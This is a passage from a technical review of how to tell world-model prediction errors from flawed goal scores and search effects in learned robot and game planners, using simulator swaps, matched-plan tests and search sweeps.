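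Even the true distance to a target can mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a simulator as the world model for 16 robot-arm tasks and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from a target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead, but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps ahead. A learned world model did almost as well on the distant targets, at 40%.

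Alrasheed and colleagues explain that progress sometimes requires a detour. For example, a robot may have to move its hand away from the target before it can grasp it, and a five-step plan gets no credit for that move. An experimenter who gives a short-horizon planner the true goal therefore needs to score progress as well as success. Otherwise the planner may fail even when both the world model and the goal are true.

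### All four combinations

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly complete two-by-two experiment with LeWorldModel, varying the world model and the goal distance. The replacement goal distance links each of 5,000 recorded latent states to its close neighbours and measures the shortest route along those links, much like measuring the distance between two towns by road instead of in a straight line. A copy of the simulator served as the true world model and ran every candidate plan.

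The table gives success rates over 100 pairs of starts and goals. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target position, and in PushT, a pusher moves a T-shaped block into place.

| Task and steps to goal | Both parts learned | True world model only | New distance only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
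| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, the goal distance accounted for nearly all the performance loss, which supports Singh's diagnosis. On the other tasks, both parts mattered. For the distant Cube goals, the true world model added 7 points with the old distance and 24 with the new one, so the interaction was 17 points. The interaction was positive in all nine settings that You et al. tested. Someone who improved only the world model would therefore have underestimated how much the prediction errors mattered.

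The new distance is still an estimate, so the last column does not show the best possible results. Many Cube and PushT goals remained out of reach even with exact predictions. You et al. suggest that the distance may not separate states that look alike but differ in contact, such as a gripper holding the cube and one a few millimetres away.

In TwoRoom, replacing only the learned world model with the true one made the planner slightly worse at all three distances tested. Among the nearest goals, the planner missed 11 that it had reached with the learned model, and reached 3 that it had previously missed. In all 11 failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal would at first have increased the true latent distance. You et al. suggest that the learned model's prediction errors had made moving on look better than staying. If so, those errors were partly cancelling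 the error in the latent distance, as in example B. The evidence is thin, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) made only one of the two swaps and reached a different conclusion, that the planner was not searching well enough. They gave a LeWorldModel planner the true dynamics but kept the original goal distance. Over 600 episodes per task, success fell slightly on TwoRoom, from 87.7% to 85.5%, and rose on Cube, from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, neither of the planner's two recorded searches contained a candidate that reached the goal.

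A misleading distance would produce the same pattern, because the search keeps refining whichever candidates score best on it. The planner used by You and colleagues had the same number of candidates and rounds, and it reached every TwoRoom goal with the new distance and true predictions, so its search budget was large enough. Gao and colleagues raised success to 99.2% by starting the search from recorded demonstrations, but they also added a learned score for promising actions, so this result doesn't isolate the search as the cause either.

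The world model can also cause nearly all the failures. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) uses code inferred from data as its world model. Replacing that code with the physics simulator MuJoCo raised success from 22% to 96% on PushT and from 72% to 100% on a task with a two-jointed arm. When one swap brings success this close to 100%, the remaining parts must be adequate, so the other half of the experiment matters less. In You and colleagues' tests on PushT, by contrast, a true world model alone never added more than 15 points. Failures on the same task can therefore come from a bad world model in one system and a bad goal distance in another.

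### Exact predictions that made learning collapse

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned world model with the true one in methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Like MBPO, these methods train a policy and a value estimate on short rollouts that start from recorded states. They also subtract a penalty from the reward where the world model is uncertain, because their designers expected the policy to exploit the model's errors. If those errors had been the main problem, exact predictions should have helped.

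Instead, performance collapsed. MOBILE, a leading method, averaged 96.7 on nine simulated running, walking and hopping datasets with its learned model but only 38.5 with the true one, and its score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine. The replacement supplied both true next states and true rewards, so neither a wrong model nor a wrong goal could explain the collapse, which left the value estimate as the remaining explanation.

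To train the value estimate, the program sets the value of each state to the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps, and some state can be reached on the fifth step but no earlier, whatever the policy does. The program uses that state's value to train the value of the state before it. But the rollout always ends there, so the program never learns what follows and never corrects that state's value. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

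An untrained value is arbitrary, and the policy moves towards whichever values are too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 points at the end of a five-step rollout adds about 96 points to the value estimate four steps earlier. Further updates use the inflated estimates, so they can keep growing.

Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple environment where a point moves around a plane. The world model and reward were exact, but rollouts lasted only 10 steps of a 30-step task. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Supplying correct values for the edge-of-reach states, and changing nothing else, solved the problem completely, although these were only 0.4% of the states used in training. Replacing the value estimates in this way gives more direct evidence of the cause than the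 collapse itself.

The same sign of trouble appeared with learned models. Without a penalty, value estimates on one walking dataset rose above 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step. But the rewards in the imagined rollouts stayed below 10 and were close to the true ones. On one running dataset, they averaged 4.89 per step, compared with 5.01 with the true model. The policy had therefore not found a source of enormous false rewards in the world model.

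The uncertainty penalties had apparently worked by accident. They are largest far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common, so they discouraged the policy from going there. A true world model has no uncertainty, so the swap removed both the prediction errors and the penalty, which had guarded against a different error. The collapse alone therefore shows that exact predictions are not enough, but it does not show that the original prediction errors were harmless.

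A second comparison fills that gap. Sims and colleagues dropped the penalty on the world model and trained several value estimates instead, using the lowest one in each update. They call this method RAVL. These are the average scores on the nine datasets:

| World model | MOBILE, penalty on model uncertainty | RAVL, lowest of several value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| True | 38.5 | 96.0 |

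Once the value estimates were under control, exact predictions improved the average score by only about two points, so prediction errors did little harm on these datasets. The comparison is not exact, because Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true model. They also note that world models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate. On tasks with camera images, they kept the uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results, which suggests that prediction errors matter more there.

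Later work by Ni and colleagues extended the analysis and supported the diagnosis, but proposed long rollouts as the remedy instead. The collapse they saw with shorter rollouts happened with learned world models, so it doesn't depend on artificially supplying a perfect one.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a broader problem with short rollouts. The shorter the rollout, the more often training has to build one value estimate on another, so biases can accumulate even if training eventually covers every state.

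### Goals fitted to a flawed world model

A replacement experiment assumes that the true goal can score whatever the learned world model predicts. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows why this assumption can fail, using a game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a hit on the bullseye adds 20.

The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. In one version, the patch is too small to show both the target and the bullet approaching it, so the model draws a misshapen explosion when the bullet hits. The exact reward function checks for the explosions that the real game draws, finds none in the predicted image, and gives no points for the hit. The planner then predicts that every shot loses a point and earns nothing, although the hit is real and the reward function follows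 the real game's rules.

Talvitie instead trained a reward function on the world model's own images. The program ran the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trained the reward function to give each predicted image the reward the game gave at that step. The reward function could then assign 20 points to a misshapen explosion. With a world model trained to recover from its own mistakes, this reward function let the planner do about as well as with perfect predictions. The same method failed with the exact reward function. A reward function trained only on real images also did poorly.

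The learned reward function even did better than the exact one when the world model was capable of perfect predictions. Noise in that model's training data still left some errors in its rollouts. The exact reward function depended on particular arrangements of pixels, while the learned one could still detect a hit in an imperfect image.

Talvitie's theorem explains how this is possible. Let sₜ be the game's state after a sequence of actions, zₜ the state that the world model predicts after the same actions, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. If the environment is deterministic and the rollout chooses actions without looking at the state, the average error in the predicted return is at most

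the sum over steps t of γᵗ⁻¹ × the average of |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|.

The bound has no separate term for world-model error. If the model draws every explosion wrongly but the reward function still gives each image the right number of points, the bound is zero. Under the simulation lemma, the same wrong images count as transition errors, so the bound on the error in the return could be large. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never looser than the corresponding bound that adds reward and prediction errors separately.

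The designers' goal defines the value of real outcomes, but it may not define the value of an image that the game can never produce. Two reward functions can agree on every real image and give opposite scores to a misshapen explosion. The result for "learned world model, true goal" in the two-by-two table then depends on which reward function the experimenter uses, and a poor result doesn't show that the goal or the world model alone is at fault. Either better predictions or a reward function fitted to the existing predictions would fix the planner.

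Singh also found that the learned step estimate was less accurate on imagined frames than on real ones, and that the gap was much larger with the less accurate world model. With the world model that reached 98% success, the estimate was wrong by an average of 12.5 steps on real frames and 12.9 on imagined ones, an increase of 3%. With the original LeWorldModel weights, whose one-step prediction error was about 3.5 times as large, a step estimate trained on real frames was wrong by an average of 10.4 steps on real frames and 18.0 on imagined ones, an increase of 74%.

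Neither part alone explains that increase. The step estimate was reasonably accurate on real frames, and the less accurate predictions were still good enough for a simpler goal. Replacing the original distance with the distance between recovered positions raised this world model's success on distant goals from 14% to 70%. Singh trained a new step estimate on both real and imagined latent states, which reduced the increase in error from 74% to 11%, but success reached only 34%.

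Which goal works better therefore depends on the world model. With the more accurate model, the step estimate scored 98% and the recovered positions 88%. With the less accurate model, the step estimate scored 34% and the recovered positions 70%. Testing with only one model would have led to the wrong choice of goal for the other. Each swap also changes which plans the search finds and which states it visits, which can be avoided by scoring a fixed set of plans.

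## Scoring the same plans by imagined and by actual outcomes

In a matched-plan test, the experimenter picks a starting state, has a planner propose several plans, and runs every plan in the simulator from that same state. The learned goal then scores each plan twice, once on the world model's predicted outcome and once on the actual outcome. If only the scores on actual outcomes rank the plans correctly, the predictions are at fault. If those scores also rank the plans incorrectly, the fault lies in the learned goal or in the latent states it compares. The experimenter has to run the rejected plans too, because a record of the chosen plan's failures may not be enough to identify their source, as Zhu and colleagues proved.

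Suppose the robot arm can push the cup slowly, at medium speed or fast. The score measures how far an outcome is from a picture of the goal, so lower is better. The table shows three robots with the same predicted scores but different scores for the actual outcomes.

| Push | Real distance from mark | Predicted outcome, all robots | Actual outcome, robot A | Actual outcome, robot B | Actual outcome, robot C |
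|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 cm | 7 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 6 cm | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Fast | 12 cm | 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

All three robots choose the fast push, the worst of the three plans. If robot A scored the plans by their actual outcomes, it would choose the slow push, so the error is in its predictions. Robot B would still choose the fast push, so better predictions wouldn't help it.

Robot C would choose the medium push if it scored the actual outcomes, so its world model and its goal score are both at fault. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for dividing the loss in such cases. The fast push ends 11 cm farther from the mark than the slow one. Scoring the actual outcomes would reduce this gap by 6 cm, so 6 cm of the loss is due to prediction and the other 5 cm to the goal score. The prediction part can be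 negative if wrong predictions happen to lead to a better choice than the actual outcomes would.

One trained model can have both kinds of fault. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts by LeWorldModel to move a cube. In one, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its target, while a rejected plan would have left it 1.49 cm away. The chosen plan still got the better goal score on the actual outcomes, 207 against 345 (lower is better). In another attempt, a rejected plan correctly scored better than the chosen one on the actual outcomes, 81 against 227, but worse on the predicted outcomes, 55 against 3. A single decision is therefore weak evidence of which fault is more common in a model.

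### Five world models on four tasks

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five families of world model. They used four tasks: PushT, TwoRoom, Cube and Reacher. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target pose. Each task had 64 starts, with 300 plans per start taken from the last round of LeWorldModel's search.

For each start, they compared the order of the goal scores with the order of the physical errors, such as the block's distance from its target. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average correlation for predicted outcomes, then for actual outcomes.

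| World model | PushT | TwoRoom | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.193 → 0.631 | 0.060 → 0.300 | 0.464 → 0.975 | 0.020 → 0.033 |
| PLDM | 0.267 → 0.549 | 0.093 → 0.322 | 0.444 → 0.737 | 0.004 → −0.052 |
| PreJEPA | 0.097 → 0.516 | 0.080 → 0.642 | 0.518 → 0.793 | 0.035 → −0.001 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.017 → 0.293 | 0.137 → 0.700 | 0.270 → 0.740 | 0.013 → −0.042 |
| DINO-WM | 0.278 → 0.564 | 0.117 → 0.707 | 0.633 → 0.700 | 0.033 → −0.004 |

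On Reacher, LeWorldModel's goal score was nearly perfect when computed from actual outcomes, so prediction errors had caused almost all the misranking. On PushT, prediction errors caused a large part of the misranking for every family, but the goal score also ranked actual outcomes imperfectly. On Cube, the goal score was uninformative for every family even when computed from actual outcomes. Exact ties between plans don't explain this. In a later set of 256 Cube starts, 155 had no two plans with the same physical error, and the correlations on those 155 were still between −0.062 and 0.064 for the four families tested.

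A gap between the two correlations doesn't always mean the model has learned the dynamics badly. PLDM's correlation for predicted outcomes on Reacher rose from 0.444 to 0.718 when the model also received whatever real frames were available from before the start. They probably helped because a single frame doesn't show how fast the arm is moving.

Scoring plans by their actual outcomes doesn't set an upper limit on performance either. With those extra frames, the 30 plans that PLDM scored best on predicted outcomes had an average physical error of 1.14, compared with 1.59 for the 30 it scored best on actual outcomes. Prediction errors apparently compensated for a flaw in the goal score, as they may have done beside the doorway in TwoRoom.

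Other matched-plan tests also found that whether the world model or the goal is more at fault depends on the task. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how much worse the best-scored plan was than the best available one. On their scale, 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 is no better than picking at random. With the world model JEPA-WM, scoring actual outcomes instead of imagined ones reduced this loss from 0.61 to 0.06 on a maze task, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. They therefore attributed most of the loss to prediction in the maze and to the goal distance in PushT. Min and colleagues found that prediction mattered more on PushT, but they measured only the block's position and angle, while Zhang and Li also counted the pusher's position.

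As a control, Zhang and Li scored the actual outcomes against the goal from a different episode. On the maze, PushT and a navigation task, the plans chosen this way were no better than random ones. The original ranking therefore depended on the particular goal rather than on a general preference for certain outcomes.

The results for Cube seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues executed 128 plans from each start and checked whether scoring the actual outcomes would have led to a nearly optimal choice. For every combination of model and task, including LeWorldModel on Cube, it would have corrected more than half of the bad choices. The difference may come from what each study measured. A goal score can give the top rank to an outcome that closely matches the goal picture and still order the rest no better than chance. One excellent plan would also have little effect on a correlation over 300 plans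 or an average over the best 30. The studies also used different starts and plans, so the conflict remains unresolved.

### Errors shared by all plans

Min and colleagues also split prediction error into a part shared by all plans from the same start and a part that differs between plans. For each plan, they subtract the actual latent state from the predicted one. The average of these differences is the shared error, and each plan's difference minus that average is its plan-specific error. The mean squared prediction error equals the squared size of the shared error plus the mean squared size of the plan-specific errors.

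Suppose three pushes leave the cup 2, 4 and 6 mm to the right of the mark. The world model predicts 5, 4 and 3 mm, and also places the cup 10 mm too high each time. The height error contributes 100 to the mean squared error, while the sideways errors of 3, 0 and −3 mm contribute only 6. But the sideways errors reverse the ranking of the plans, while the height error doesn't affect it because it adds the same amount to every plan's squared distance from the goal.

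A shared error can also reverse the ranking. If the model's only error were to predict every cup 10 mm too far left, the predicted positions would be −8, −6 and −4 mm. Lu and colleagues note that a shared error acts like a shift of the goal in the opposite direction. Here the planner makes the same choices as one with perfect predictions and a goal 10 mm too far right. The matched-plan test tells these two planners apart, because scoring the actual outcomes gives the right order only for the planner whose goal is correct.

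Min and colleagues tested which part of the error matters more in practice, the part shared across plans or the part specific to each plan. They used 256 new starts per task and four of the model families, which gave 16 combinations of model and task. In each, they used the actual outcomes to correct one part of the error and left the other in place. The shared part was larger in 14 combinations. In six of those, correcting the smaller, plan-specific part improved both the ranking and the physical results of the 30 best-scored plans more than correcting the shared part did. Correcting the shared part was not reliably better on either measure in any of the 16.

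DINO-WM on Reacher is an extreme example from the original 64 starts. Correcting the shared part removed 92% of the squared error but raised the rank correlation only from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the other 8% raised it to 0.836.

These corrections use the actual outcomes, which a planner doesn't have when it chooses. The plan-specific correction also has more information, because it uses the differences among 300 outcomes, while the shared correction uses only their average. The comparison therefore doesn't show which part would be easier to fix by training. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, the simulator executed the average of the 30 best-scored plans, and correcting the shared part worked better on PushT and Reacher, so plan-specific corrections don't always work better.

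Lu and colleagues measure harmful error differently. They exclude any error that only adds a constant to every plan's score or multiplies every score by the same positive number, since neither changes the planner's choice. Extra training reduced prediction error by 23% for both DINO-WM on PushT and LeWorldModel on Cube, but it reduced harmful error by 19% for DINO-WM and 3% for LeWorldModel. On new starts, the training closed 57% of the gap between choosing by predicted and by actual outcomes on PushT, but only 8% on Cube.

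### When the actual outcomes are still ranked wrongly

A wrong ranking of actual outcomes has several possible causes. The latent state may lack the necessary information, or the distance may not use information the state contains, as in Singh's experiment with the goal distance. The target may also lie too far beyond the end of the plan. Alrasheed and colleagues found that this can make a planner fail even with perfect predictions.

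Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, separate distortion in the latent states from prediction error in a bound. Let c be an outcome's real distance from the goal and ε the largest prediction error, measured as a latent distance. Suppose that converting real states to latent states multiplies distances by a factor between μ and L. The plan's score then lies between μc − ε and Lc + ε. A plan at real distance c₁ is certain to score better than one at a greater distance c₂ if

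μc₂ > Lc₁ + 2ε.

With μ = 0.8, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, a plan that ends 1 unit from the goal always beats one that ends 2 units away, because 1.6 is greater than 1.4. It may lose to a plan that ends 1.5 units away, because 1.2 is less than 1.4. Perfect predictions would reduce ε to zero, but the distortion could still reverse the ranking of plans that end at similar distances from the goal.

The planner's final candidates are close in merit and hard to rank. Wang and colleagues measured how well LeWorldModel's predicted scores ranked plans on PushT. The rank correlation was 0.403 for random plans, 0.227 halfway through the search and 0.036 among the final 30. A test on random plans can therefore overstate how well the scores rank the final candidates.

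*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests the world model without using a learned goal. It first checks whether a simple formula can recover a chosen quantity, such as a simulated cheetah's speed, from the latent states of real observations, and whether the formula can capture how different actions really change that quantity. The paper compares the real effects with those the world model predicts only if both checks succeed, because otherwise an apparent prediction error might come from the formula or from missing information.

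Three LeWorldModel networks passed both checks on the cheetah task. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the action has no effect, the formula scored between 0.13 and 0.20 on real end states and between −6.33 and −3.36 on predicted ones. The formula was weak even on real end states, but the predictions were clearly much worse.

On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, real end states gave scores between 0.73 and 0.79, while predicted end states gave −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 for three training runs of the same design. The severity of the fault can therefore vary a lot between runs.

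Comparing whole latent states would have missed the problem with the cheetah. The predicted change in the whole state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, but the part that encoded speed was about 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real effect. Vakalis did not test whether these errors made a planner fail.

### From better rankings to better control

The matched-plan test needs a simulator that can restore the exact starting state, including speeds and contacts that a picture may not show. On a physical robot, each plan would start from a slightly different state. The results also depend on which plans are scored. In Min and colleagues' study, LeWorldModel's planner proposed all the plans, so the results for the other four families may miss plans that exploit those families' particular errors.

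Better scores on fixed plans have not reliably led to better control. Min and colleagues trained prediction networks with several new objectives and tested two of them in full control, where the planner searches and replans. On Reacher, one objective reduced the plan-specific error by 8.4% compared with standard training, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (uncertainty range −8.1 to +3.5). Neither objective reliably raised success on any task. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring functions that ranked fixed plans better but did not raise success.

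Lu and colleagues had somewhat better results from averaging the scores of three separately trained networks and penalizing disagreement among them. On PushT, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%. But the average gain over nine comparisons planned in advance was only half a percentage point.

The test also misses good plans that the planner never proposed. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a plan that is known to succeed and scores its predicted outcome. If that plan scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the plan if the search had found it. The search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM on PushT, but in none of 67 on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

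On Metaworld, scoring the actual outcomes showed that prediction was the main problem. Among pairs of plans for the same task, one successful and one not, the goal score ranked the successful plan higher 98% of the time on actual outcomes but only 25% on predicted ones. Chance would be 50%. The 25% figure probably reflects model exploitation, since the planner had chosen many of the failed plans for their predicted scores.

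Jia and colleagues also damaged a world model on purpose by reducing the numerical precision of DINO-WM's prediction network on PushT. They left the goal score, tasks and planner unchanged. In 22% of its failures at full precision, the planner had tried a plan that scored at least as well as the known solution. This rose to 80% at six bits and 100% at three.

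## Varying the amount of search

A search sweep measures how the imagined and real returns change as the same planner searches more. It keeps the learned parts fixed, whereas the matched-plan test keeps the plans fixed. Sweeps are easy to run because most planners have a setting for the amount of search. But a sweep alone doesn't show whether the world model or the goal is wrong, because more search exploits errors in either.

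Suppose two robot arms choose among pushes. Each computes a plan's chance of leaving the cup upright on the mark, and the experimenter varies how many plans it compares:

| Plans compared | Imagined success, both robots | Real success, both robots | Learned goal's rating of actual outcomes, robot A | Learned goal's rating of actual outcomes, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
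| 100 | 75% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 45% | 45% | 85% |

The usual sweep records only the imagined and real success rates, which are the same for both robots. The robots differ in how their learned goals rate the actual outcomes. Robot A's learned goal rates them correctly, so its wrong predictions caused the search to choose bad plans. Robot B's predictions were correct, but its learned goal counts many toppled cups as successes.

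Repeating the sweep with the true simulator as the world model also distinguishes the two robots. Robot A would improve as it compared more plans, while robot B's success would still peak at 100 plans and then fall. In a system with both faults, the simulator might only delay the decline. The experimenter also has to check whether the simulator supplies true rewards as well as true next states. If it supplies both and the decline disappears, errors in either the reward predictions or the next-state predictions could have caused the decline.

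### Width, depth and refinement

A planner can search more by comparing more candidate plans (width), planning further ahead (depth), or improving its candidates for more rounds (refinement). Greater depth can hurt because prediction errors accumulate, but it can also help because the value estimate at the end counts for less. Refinement moves plans away from their starting points, often towards actions unlike any in the recorded data.

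Many sweeps change two of these at once. In MuZero's tree search, each simulation follows a path down the tree and adds one new predicted state, so extra simulations make the tree both broader and deeper. In an exhaustive search with four possible actions, increasing the depth from 1 to 4 raises the number of action sequences from 4 to 256. A planner that scores 9,000 sequences in 30 rounds of 300 also searches very differently from one that scores 9,000 random sequences once.

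### Tree search with learned and exact models

The early evidence comes from MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They trained it to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second, and then gave the trained system up to ten seconds, about 100 times longer. Even with the longest searches, its strength kept pace with that of AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. On 57 Atari games, the average score rose until about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell slightly.

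Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the Atari sweep using the real games for search in place of the learned model. MuZero also learned its rewards and value estimates, which could also have been inaccurate. The curve may also have flattened because MuZero already played well with a single simulation per move, leaving little room for more search to improve its play.

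In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations per action on seven tasks, using first the learned model and then the environment's simulator. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below the score at the original budget. With the simulator, longer searches tended to help on every task but one, although the median gain was only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the search could use information from the simulator that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

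The clearest result came from Minipacman, a small version of the same game, played in mazes the agents had not seen before. With the learned model, scores improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, the decline began only at 3,125. Errors in the learned model therefore explain the early drop, but not the later decline with the simulator, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to errors in the value estimates and in the policy that guides the search.

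Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of favouring the actions the policy makes most likely. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five possible actions, five steps of search let the planner try each action once and pick the one with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than following the policy without searching. The simulator's predictions were exact, so the value estimates must have been at fault, but without the simulator the collapse would have looked like model exploitation. They suggest that the value estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

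Another experiment varied search depth and the number of simulations separately during training. Agents limited to a two-step search tree still performed reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban. The number of simulations affected performance much more, though too many made it worse in several environments. Because search also produced the agents' training data and targets, the results combine the effects of model exploitation with those of better or worse training.

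In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues removed the value estimates from the search and scored states by random rollouts in the model instead. They compared a search guided by the policy with one that treated all actions alike. With the learned model, the unguided search failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but did much worse than the same search with the true model.

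With the policy's guidance, enough search in the learned model improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by less than search in the true model did. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the policy. The search used no learned value estimates, so these gaps must come from the predicted states or rewards. He and colleagues also found that the model predicted returns more accurately for action sequences that the agent was more likely to take, so the policy guides the search towards plans that the model predicts well.

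Guidance from the policy can therefore hide errors in the value estimates and the model. If real performance stays flat as a guided search grows, both may be accurate, or the policy may be steering the search away from their errors.

### Refining a plan for longer

Recent planners often start with a few action sequences and improve them by following gradients, so researchers can vary the amount of refinement alone. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. The planner uses a three-level world model, H-JEPA, to choose subgoals at the upper levels and movements at the lowest. It refines its plans for up to 90 gradient steps per level.

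At 720 saved states, the researchers ran the plans found after 0, 10, 30 and 90 search steps, restarting the simulator from the same state each time. They measured the latent distance from the subgoal to both the predicted endpoint and the endpoint the robot reached. The actual distance went from 25.3 to 23.0, 22.8 and finally 23.4. The difference between the two distances, which they call optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Between 0 and 90 steps, the predicted distance therefore fell by about 10 points and the actual distance by only 1.9, with all of that gain coming in the first 30 steps.

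The same learned distance scored both endpoints, so the growing gap is evidence of world-model error. The goal could also be wrong, because a lower latent distance may not mean the robot is closer to where it should be.

Liu and colleagues explain the growth by noting that a plan's predicted distance equals its actual distance minus its optimism. A gradient step can therefore reduce the predicted distance by improving the plan or by making the prediction more optimistic. Suppose pushing a cup slightly faster reduces the actual distance by 2 and raises optimism by 3. The predicted distance falls by 5, of which 2 is real improvement. Once the push reaches its best speed, pushing faster no longer reduces the actual distance, but it still raises optimism by 3. The planner therefore keeps increasing the speed, and the outcome gets worse.

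Choosing among given plans requires less of the world model, because errors that all the plans share cancel out when the planner compares them. Liu and colleagues tested this at 300 states with eight plans from each of three sources: long gradient searches, recorded movements from similar states, and a network trained to propose movements towards a given goal. A planner choosing at random would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

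| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted with actual distance | Best plan picked | Actual distance of picked plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same world model ranked recorded and proposed plans fairly well, but it ranked the plans found by its own long searches no better than chance. This may be partly because the searched plans were closer in merit, but that would not explain why the model overestimated them so much more. The recorded plans were the easiest to rank but still gave the worst results, because nobody had chosen them for the current goal.

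The effect of width also depended on where the plans came from. Giving the gradient search five times as many starting plans at the lowest level changed average success from 72.0% to 70.0%. In a planner that chose among proposals without refining them, success across three world models rose from 44.7% with one proposal per level to 68.7% with 8 to 16 and 78.7% with 100 to 200.

Refining each plan by gradient steps also helped. In tests with one world model and a fixed number of proposals, two steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, while twenty steps gave 90.7%. A penalty kept each plan close to its original proposal. With the same frozen world model, success can therefore rise, stay flat or peak as search increases, depending on which kind of search the experimenter varies.

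Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the number of updates used to refine a plan at a single decision. The task was PushT, and the planner used one of two related versions of LeWorldModel. In each of 16 cases (eight scenes with each version), the program replayed the same first ten commands. The planner then refined its next plan with 4, 8 or 12 updates, and every later plan with 8. The runs compared within each case therefore had the same history before that decision, whereas in an ordinary sweep the earlier history can differ.

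The planner succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 updates, in 8 cases with 8 updates, and in 7 cases with 12 updates. Extra updates never turned a failure into a success, and they turned two successes into failures, both in the same scene. With one version of the model, the plan found after 4 updates had a predicted distance of 19.7 and succeeded, while 8 or 12 updates lowered the predicted distance to 10.3 and the plan failed. With the other version, 4 or 8 updates gave a predicted distance of 21.7 and a success, while 12 updates gave 7.5 and a failure.

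One scene is weak evidence that extra refinement usually does harm. Chen also lists several possible causes without settling on one: inaccurate predictions, a misleading distance, unfamiliar actions, contact between objects, a short horizon and later decisions. In one of the failed attempts, the block's angle was within tolerance, so the error must have been in the position of the block or the pusher. The world model may have predicted that position wrongly, or the latent distance may have given it too little weight. Scoring the actual endpoint with the same latent distance, as Liu and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

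*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) varied the number of refinement rounds across several world models and tasks. On PushT, a planner using the world model INTACT succeeded 96% of the time after either 8 or 30 rounds, although the chosen actions differed. On Reacher, the same system succeeded 100% of the time with one round but 85% with the full budget. With LeWorldModel on Reacher, however, the paper's procedure for finding an adequate budget gave 80% of the full budget. The researchers didn't repeat the sweep with a simulator, so INTACT's drop from 100% to 85% could come from the predictions or the goal distance.

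### Deeper search with a known error

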